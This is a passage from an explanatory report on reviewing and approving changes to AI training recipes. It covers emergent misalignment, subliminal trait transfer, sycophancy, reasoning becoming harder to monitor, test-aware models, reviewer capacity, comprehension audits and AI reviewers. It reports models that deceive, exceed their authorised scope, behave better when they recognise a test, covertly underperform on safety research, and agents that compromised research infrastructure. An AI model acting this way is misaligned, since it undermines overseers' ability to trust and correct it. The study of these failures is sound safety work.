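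In a 2026 paper, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that a model learns general misalignment more easily than the narrow kind. To keep the bad behaviour narrow, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. This partly explains existing results, but reviewers cannot yet use it to predict what else a model will learn from a new set of tasks.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

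A model can also pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to that trait. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out answers that contained anything but numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

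Misalignment spread in the same way. The researchers took number lists from a model trained on insecure code and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy trained on the filtered lists still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions.

The researchers also proved a simple case. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then move by a small amount *Δ_T*. If the student takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all, its own movement *Δ_S* satisfies

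*Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0*

To a first approximation, training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs never moves the student away from any trait the teacher learned, even when those outputs have nothing to do with that trait.

In the experiments, the trait generally passed only between models that shared starting weights. The risk is therefore greatest when a lab's helper models come from the same base model as the one in training, which is common. Simon Schrodi and colleagues later found that rewording the prompts was usually enough to stop the transfer.

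A reviewer could read every list of numbers and find nothing wrong. The team would still catch the change with the last of the nine screening questions, which covers one model influencing another by a new route. To answer it, the team needs to know which model generated the data but does not have to predict the data's effects.

### Two OpenAI updates

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon posted examples of ChatGPT flattering them and praising terrible ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the combination may have made the model more flattering, partly because the new signal weakened the main one, which had limited flattery.

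The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so it had to weigh good scores against a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. A change-control board might well have classed the new training signal as major, but it would have seen the same good scores.

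In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model whose tests had revealed a problem. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The release had been due in October. People had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

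OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its work to the user. The improvement and the regressions may have been related, because a model that checks back less often needs less help but also gets fewer corrections.

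OpenAI's tests worked here because they measured the behaviours that got worse, though only after the company had trained the model.

### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

Some recipe faults damage the evidence that a lab uses to find other faults. Like OpenAI, Anthropic accidentally let graders see the written reasoning that monitors rely on, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes. The grader could see the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before anyone noticed. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training.

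Finding the larger error required no theory of training. Redwood Research thinks that reading 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have been enough. The error affected 8% of episodes, so a sample of that size would miss it about once in 4,000 attempts. The same sample would miss the smaller error 99% of the time. A lab can also test a grader automatically by altering only the reasoning in a stored episode and checking whether the score changes.

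The effect on the models is much less certain. Anthropic did not rely heavily on written reasoning in its safety argument for Mythos Preview. One of Redwood's researchers guesses that other features of Anthropic's training did more than these errors to make its models reveal less of their reasoning. So even now that the errors have been identified, nobody can say how much difference they made.

OpenAI has the opposite problem with GPT-6 Astra. It has measured the effect but not found the cause. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model respects security limits better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its reasoning is harder to monitor. It tends to write less, and what it writes often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. It can also do more without writing anything. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve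 mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve only those that take a person under four minutes.

OpenAI is fairly confident that graders did not score Astra's reasoning to any significant extent, and it doubts that the model's design caused the decline. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more calculation before it writes a word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed by the precedent. They expected other companies to adopt the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had been working on the cause of the decline. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues urged companies that rely on monitoring not to make changes that reduce it further.

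Something similar may be happening at Anthropic. Its Mythos 5.1 model is unusually good at controlling the content of its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### How well small runs predict large ones

Developers can sometimes predict the results of a large run very accurately. A model's average error in predicting the next token, *L*, usually falls along a smooth curve as the training compute *C* grows:

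*L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c*

Developers estimate the constants *a*, *b* and *c* from small runs and extend the curve. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error this way, from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute.

Choosing between two recipes is harder. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tested this in 2025 by training models of up to 1 billion weights on 25 different datasets. When they compared two datasets using models with 150 million weights, they correctly picked the better one for the largest models about 80% of the time. A lab that made 20 such decisions would get about four wrong, though probably in the closest comparisons, where mistakes matter least. The largest models in that study were only about seven times the size of the 150-million-weight models, while NVIDIA's trial of legal data for Ultra had to predict results for a model about 18 times larger than the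 one it tested.

Results on individual tasks are even less predictable. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published results and found that performance on a task improved predictably with scale only 39% of the time.

These figures all measure ability. Safety problems can be entirely absent from the small model. Betley's group fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, on the insecure code and found almost no emergent misalignment unless they asked it to answer in code format. A developer who tested the data on the small model would probably have approved it for the large one.

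Trends from earlier models can also reverse. OpenAI had described its earlier models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, and in those models, more reinforcement learning was associated with less ability to control their own reasoning text. Astra's ability to do this increased during reinforcement learning.

### Why changes interact

The GPT-4o update shows why approving changes one at a time is not enough. With *k* changes, the number of pairs is

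*k(k − 1) / 2*

so 20 changes make 190 pairs. They also make 1,140 groups of three and more than a million possible combinations. A lab that wanted to check every pair in its own training run would need 190 runs, each with two of the changes.

Two changes interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. To measure this, a lab needs four models: one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both. The errors in all four measurements add up, so for the same precision, each model needs twice as many trials as in a comparison of two models. Because there are also twice as many models, the total number of trials is four times as large.

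One classic statistical design estimates the separate effects of up to 23 changes from only 24 training runs, with about half the changes switched on in each. It assumes that interactions between changes are small. If they aren't, the interaction between two changes can be mistaken for the effect of a third. A lab could run this many experiments on small models, but the results may not carry over to large ones. At full size, the practical option is to test all the changes together and, if something looks wrong, remove the most suspicious ones first.

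Most of the 190 pairs are probably harmless. Engineers can first check the pairs that act on the same behaviour, such as two graders that score the same answers. In OpenAI's case, the new user ratings and the existing training signal were such a pair, and someone might have asked how the balance between them would shift.

### The statistics of comparing two models

Suppose the old model misbehaves in 1% of test conversations and the new one in 1.5%. By the sample-size formula given with the screening questions, a lab needs about 7,700 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With only 500 per model, it would miss the increase about nine times out of ten. The formula's factor of 7.84 is 2.8 squared, because the true difference must be 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in the measured difference. A measured difference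 must be at least 1.96 standard errors to count as significant at the 5% level, and the true difference must be another 0.84 above that to give the 80% chance of detection.

That calculation assumes perfect grading. If a grader misses a fifth of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the good conversations, the lab needs about 19,600 conversations per model. The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent, but a lab might run 500 scenarios 16 times each. If repeats of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, with a correlation of 0.2, those 8,000 conversations contain about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. Giving both models the same scenarios recovers some of the lost information.

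Testing many behaviours creates the opposite problem. If nothing has changed and a lab runs 40 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

*1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%*

Reviewers who see a false alarm with nearly every change will soon start to dismiss alarms, including real ones. The lab can use a stricter threshold by dividing the 5% by 40, but it then needs about 16,300 conversations per model to detect the same increase. Alternatively, it can rerun any test that raises an alarm, using new questions. The chance that any false alarm recurs in the second round is about 10%, but a real problem that each round would catch 80% of the time has only a 64% chance of being caught in both.

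Comparing two models also can't establish that a particular recipe change caused the difference between them. If failure rates typically vary by 0.2 percentage points either way between runs that differ only in their random seed, a half-point gap between one old model and one new one could still be luck, and testing them on more conversations would not help. The lab would need several runs of each recipe, which it cannot afford at full size. It can still reject the new model for being worse, since that decision does not depend on the cause.

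### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a turbine blade, a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had a near-final version of Astra for three days before its release. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. OpenAI reported that, across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was in an evaluation in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

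Changes in how often a model recognises tests can hide changes in its behaviour. At the lower of those two settings, an older model, GPT-5.5, mentioned evaluation in 28% of samples. In the extreme case, a model would never misbehave when it recognised a test and would otherwise act as it does outside tests. GPT-5.5 would then show its usual behaviour in 72% of tests and Astra in 59%. Astra's real rate of misbehaviour could be 23% higher than GPT-5.5's without changing its score relative to the older model.

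A model that says it suspects a test does not necessarily act on that suspicion, and researchers have trouble telling when it does. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security exercises. Astra went beyond the permitted targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions were more explicit. It often considered whether the exercise was a simulation, and the institute could not yet say how much this had affected Astra's actions. If a model breaks rules only when it knows it is in a simulation, the tests would make it look worse than it is in practice.

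Running more trials cannot correct this kind of error, because it affects every trial. Labs can make tests more realistic or compare them with records of real use. After its experience with the model built for very long tasks, OpenAI wrote that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

### Controlling a change without predicting it

Drug makers can't fully predict what a change will do either, but their regulators control changes by sorting them by potential harm and looking at evidence from the finished product. This can miss rare harms, as it did with Eprex, but it catches many other problems. The objection therefore weakens the case for approving minor changes on paperwork alone more than the case for comparing models before and after a change.

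A drug-style comparison can also reverse the burden of proof. Usually a lab looks for a significant difference and goes ahead with the change if it finds none, so a harmful change is more likely to pass if the test is small. The lab could instead set a limit in advance, such as half a percentage point, and require the training team to show that the new model is worse by no more than that. A small test would then make the change less likely to pass. If both models had a true misbehavior rate of 1%, the team would need about 6,200 conversations with each for an 80% chance of passing.

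Drug regulators also have decades of experience with which changes cause problems. Labs have much less, but they can start to build it by recording a prediction for each change and later checking a random sample. If 3 of 100 sampled "minor" changes turned out to matter, the true share would probably be between about 0.6% and 8.5%, and the lab would have at least a rough idea of how much to trust its classifications.

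Researchers can compare two models' internal activity as well as their answers. OpenAI's team studying emergent misalignment found a pattern of activity associated with toxic characters. In some cases, this pattern became active when only 5% of the training data was wrong, before the ordinary test detected any misalignment. In August 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, used measurements of a dataset to predict, before training, how strongly it would push a model towards a trait such as sycophancy. This method comes closest to answering the objection. But they tested it on models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and it works only for traits that someone has thought to look for.

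Mathematical guarantees avoid the need for prediction in a different way. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a region *T* around a model's current weights in which a chosen measure of error, *φ*, stays below a limit *δ*:

*for every θ′ in T, E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ*

Here *θ′* is any set of weights in the region, *E* is the average over the kind of data the developer cares about, and *x* and *y* are an input and its correct answer. In the simplest version, each weight has its own permitted interval, such as 0.29 to 0.33. The developer can train on any data, and the method moves any weight that ends up outside its interval back to the nearest edge.

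The guarantee holds regardless of which data or algorithm produced the update. It also covers any combination of updates that ends inside the region, so nobody has to test 190 pairs. However, a small region prevents useful learning as well as damage.

The developer must allow for chance in the test data too. With *N* independent examples and an error between 0 and 1, the worst error measured across the region has to be below the limit by at least

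*√(ln(1/β) / 2N)*

to give the guarantee a confidence of 1 − *β*. For a margin of half a percentage point at 95% confidence, that takes about 60,000 examples.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried the method on small networks that read handwritten digits, on a photo classifier in which they retrained only the last layer, and on classifiers for hate speech and the tone of reviews. It matched or beat the usual ways of stopping a model from forgetting earlier tasks, and its guarantees were strong enough to be useful. But the bounds get looser as networks become deeper and wider, and in a deep network the early layers may be almost frozen. A frontier model is far larger than anything they tested, and its developer would also need a way to measure honesty over long tasks as clearly as accuracy in reading digits. The method is more likely to help first with small models inside the recipe, such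 as a classifier that filters training data, or with medical devices, where the FDA already approves some updates in advance.

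## Can human reviewers understand the changes and keep up with them?

Even when a lab compares a model before and after a change, someone has to read the comparison, decide whether the lab measured the right behaviours, and sign off on the change. AI agents can now produce changes faster than people can read them. Software companies have dealt with a milder version of this problem for decades, and surveys suggest that formal approval worked badly for many of them.

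### Outside approval in software companies

DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group that Google bought in 2018, surveys people who build and run software. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, almost 1,000 people answered questions about how their organisations approve changes and how well they deliver software. DORA measured delivery by how often an organisation released changes, how long a change took to reach users, what share of changes failed, and how quickly the organisation recovered. It then sorted the respondents into four groups, from low to elite performers.

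Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. They did find support for the idea that extra approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases, which fail more often. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes an earlier book from the same research programme, which concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process.

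The survey cannot show that approval boards caused the poor results, because everyone answered at one point in time. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so bad releases may lead to boards as well as result from them. The researchers also recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. This probably favoured people who already knew DevOps, a movement that prefers small, frequent releases to formal gates.

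DORA's current advice is more favorable to approval than the headline finding. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends peer review of each change and automated tests to catch errors early. But it warns against treating all changes equally and advises teams to flag high-risk changes for more scrutiny, which is close to sorting them into major and minor. One weakness that peer review shares with Boeing's delegated approval is that the reviewer has the same deadlines and managers as the author of the change.

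From its 2024 survey, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in software delivery stability, and suspected that AI made it too easy to put more code into each release. In the 2025 survey, AI adoption was associated with faster delivery but still with less stability.

The advice on peer review assumes that mistakes are easy to undo. The elite teams of 2019 typically restored service in under an hour and reported that between 0% and 15% of their changes failed. A web company can tolerate that. If a lab made 200 changes a week to a training recipe, a 15% failure rate would mean 30 faulty changes a week. The lab might not notice some of them for months, and returning to an old checkpoint would not correct the data and grades that the faulty model had already supplied to later models.

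The finding about large batches probably applies to training. If slow approval led a lab to save up 40 changes instead of 20 for one run, the number of pairs of changes that could interact would rise from 190 to 780. So a lab that requires sign-off but has too few reviewers could make its recipes harder to understand.

### How many reviewers a lab would need

No frontier lab publishes how often it changes its recipes, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose a lab makes 200 changes a week, each review takes four hours, and a reviewer has 30 hours a week for reviews. The lab needs

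*200 × 4 / 30 ≈ 27 reviewers*

Sorting the changes by risk reduces the total and gives the important ones far more attention.

| Class | Changes a week | Hours for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Moderate | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| Minor | 150 | 0.25 | 37.5 |
| All | 200 | | 597.5 |

The lab now needs about 20 reviewers. Major changes are 5% of the total but take two-thirds of the time, so the number of reviewers needed depends heavily on how the lab classifies its changes. If ten of the moderate changes turned out to be major, the lab would need 32 reviewers. This gives managers a reason to classify fewer changes as major.

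A company that spends billions on computing can afford 20 or 30 reviewers. Umer's flight-control company employs more checkers than programmers. Finding the reviewers would be harder than paying for them, because the people best able to judge a training change are also the people the lab wants designing the next one.

The calculation also ignores queues. Suppose only one person can review a certain kind of change. If changes arrive at random and reviews vary in length in the way that simple queueing models assume, the average wait before a review starts is

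*W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)*

where *S* is the average length of a review and *ρ* is the share of the available time for which the reviewer is busy. A major change takes 40 hours, or one and a third weeks at 30 hours a week. If the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is just over five weeks. At 95%, it is about 25 weeks. To avoid this, the lab needs spare capacity and several people who can review each kind of change.

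### Research run by agents

Two hundred changes a week may soon be a low estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, describes in detail how the company's researchers use agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that the agents completed without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices may explain part of the gain.

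The agents' abilities are uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). OpenAI staff complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. But they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, so agents already influence how OpenAI trains its strongest models.

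In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, an elevenfold increase. A researcher who spent eight hours only checking this work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent runtime. Runtime is only a rough guide to how much needs checking, since agents spend some of it on failed attempts.

People also see less of the work as the agents improve. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in July, according to OpenAI's figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed someone to step in at least once. Each intervention slowed the work, but it also made a person look at what the agent was doing.

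Anthropic has measured something slightly different, the share of its research and development work that Claude "led". According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, where "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, though it had no controlled experiment to test this.

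*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and free people from routine work. It can also widen the gap by producing more work to check and leaving fewer people with hands-on knowledge of the code. The paper adds that researchers may spend the time they save making models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

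### Approval without understanding

More reviewers would not help if none of them understood the changes they were signing. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approving AI-written work without understanding it "meaningless". A signature is supposed to show that a responsible person has considered a change and could have refused it, but a person who does not know what the change does has no basis for refusing.

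There are signs that people's understanding of code is already declining. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite randomised experiments in which programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average.

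Bodkin and colleagues examined public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI use, and the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code.

The number of human review comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for changes without detected AI use. The share of changes without detected AI use that received any formal human review stayed near 80%, so a lab that counted only completed reviews might not notice the decline in comments. For accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes, the share that people formally reviewed fell from about half to less than 30%.

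The fall in comments per line doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers did less work, because they may have spread the same effort over far more code. With 2.8 times as much code and 36% to 46% as many comments per line, the total number of comments would be about the same as before or up to 30% higher. This is a rough check, because the figures come from different groups of changes. AI tools may also catch simple mistakes before a person looks at the code. Nobody knows whether reviewers inside frontier labs behave the same way.

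### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people responsible for a piece of work, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. This audit covers a whole contribution, such as a change to a training recipe or an added dataset, however many agents worked on it.

1. Outside auditors with long-term access to the lab choose a contribution, either at random or because there are signs that nobody reviewed it properly.
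2. They study the code, experiments and records without telling the team.
3. They call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. The team must answer without AI help and show that it understood the work when it approved it.
4. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The team can appeal to a review board.
5. After a failure, the lab pauses any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team has filled the gap. Repeated failures can cost the team its authority to release anything and force the lab to withdraw earlier releases.

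The lab must not discipline anyone for a poor result, so that staff have less reason to cheat. The team must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the process it followed, and know the results well. It does not have to explain the model's behavior beyond what the field already knows.

The audits rely on sampling, as the sterility test for injections does. If one in four contributions would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in 20 would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. A lab making 200 recipe changes a week makes 2,600 a quarter, so even 90 audits would examine at most 3.5% of them. Auditors can detect a general loss of understanding at a lab this way, but they would usually miss any particular bad change.

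A team could also pass the audit and still approve a harmful change. In the emergent misalignment experiments, the researchers could explain every step of their fine-tuning, but other specialists did not expect its effects. The audit therefore tests whether people understand the change they made, which is easier than understanding how it affected the model's behaviour.

Requiring the team to understand the work collectively also has a weakness, because each question needs only one person who can answer it. At Boeing, separate groups each understood part of MCAS, but nobody assessed the whole. Auditors might have exposed this by questioning the groups together about how the parts fitted together. The auditors also question only the people who made the change, so an outside approver, such as a vice-president with a veto, might never be questioned. A lab could extend the audit to everyone who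 signs off on the change.

No lab has tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature. They suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, with two full-time outside auditors and no binding consequences. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the lab's, not counting time to set up access. Few organisations have the expertise to run these audits, and many of them depend on the labs' goodwill for access, which could make them reluctant to fail anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has promised to let them test what its staff understand.

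### Can an AI reviewer sign?

A lab that runs out of human reviewers is likely to turn to AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to ask another copy of Astra to read what the first one produced.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill, judging which of two proposals for AI safety experiments is better. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues then asked AI models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs about which the researchers felt strongly confident. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

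With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing.

Human experts also did only modestly well. Baig and colleagues chose pairs on which experts were confident, but another expert would still disagree on nearly a quarter of them. When a change raises difficult safety questions, whether it is approved will therefore sometimes depend on who reviews it. Choosing the more promising experiment is also a different task from spotting a dangerous recipe change, so a model that fails at one might do better at the other.

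Models seem better at predicting measurable results. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. An AI reviewer might therefore be good at confirming that a change will raise coding scores but much worse at judging whether it will make the model less honest.

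An AI reviewer might also deliberately do poor work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, discusses evidence that the model covertly does worse work on AI safety. He warns that a misaligned AI could use such sabotage to make sure its successor is misaligned too. An AI reviewer with the power to approve training changes would be well placed to do this.

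These results suggest giving AI reviewers more power to stop a change than to approve one. If an AI reviewer wrongly blocks a change, a person loses some time checking the objection, but if it wrongly approves one, later models may inherit the fault. An AI reviewer could therefore read all 200 changes, send back incomplete proposals and move doubtful ones into a higher class. People would sign the major and moderate changes. The AI could clear minor ones under rules a person had approved, while people checked a random sample.

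The lab would need to measure how often the AI reviewer misses something. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan's group to instruct an AI to sabotage research and see whether the lab's oversight catches it. A lab could similarly plant faulty changes among the real ones. If the reviewer caught all of 59 randomly chosen faults, the lab could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of faults of that kind. The test doesn't measure how well the reviewer catches faults that nobody thought to plant, and the result is less reliable if the model can tell which changes are tests.

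AI can also help a human reviewer by tracing which parts of the recipe a change affects or by arguing against the change. But a reviewer who reads only an AI's summary before signing hasn't reviewed the change itself. The reviewer could check a few randomly chosen points in the summary against the code and results.

### The cost of waiting

Even a well-designed review takes time, and a lab that waits may fall behind one that doesn't. The pressure not to wait grows as AI speeds up research. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the historical rate, Anthropic would lose what used to be almost eight weeks of progress in a four-week halt. The halt would also delay safety improvements, just as drug makers can wait years for permission to improve a process.

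But sign-off would rarely stop a whole lab. If a change that adds two points to coding scores waits four weeks, the lab goes without those points for that time while other research continues. Moving fast can also lead to weeks of delay. Help Net Security reports that on 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Its two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed in August, and then came the halt that lasted until 1 October. A review of recipe changes might not have prevented these stoppages.

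Common rules would spread the remaining burden across competitors, which matters because a lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do it alone. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls on frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September, calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that on the same day, OpenAI reported getting 3.1 days of agents' work for every day its researchers put in.

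A common rule would have to specify how thorough a review must be. If it required only a signature, labs could compete by making reviews shorter, and nobody outside the labs would see the difference. Bodkin and colleagues expect competition to weaken comprehension audits too, and think the strongest protection is a legal requirement that applies to all the competing labs. Such a law would not cover labs in other countries unless their governments adopted similar rules.

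A lab can reduce delays without waiting for its rivals by getting routine changes approved in advance, as the FDA allows for medical AI. If pre-approved plans covered all 150 minor changes in the earlier example and 30 of the 40 moderate ones, 180 of the 200 changes could go ahead without waiting for a reviewer. But the major changes take most of the review hours, so the lab would still need about 15 reviewers, down from 20, plus some extra time to approve the plans and check samples.

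Pre-approval would help least with a new training method or an unfamiliar kind of grader, which would still need a full review. The pressure to rush would also be strongest for these changes, because they are the most likely to put a lab ahead of its competitors.
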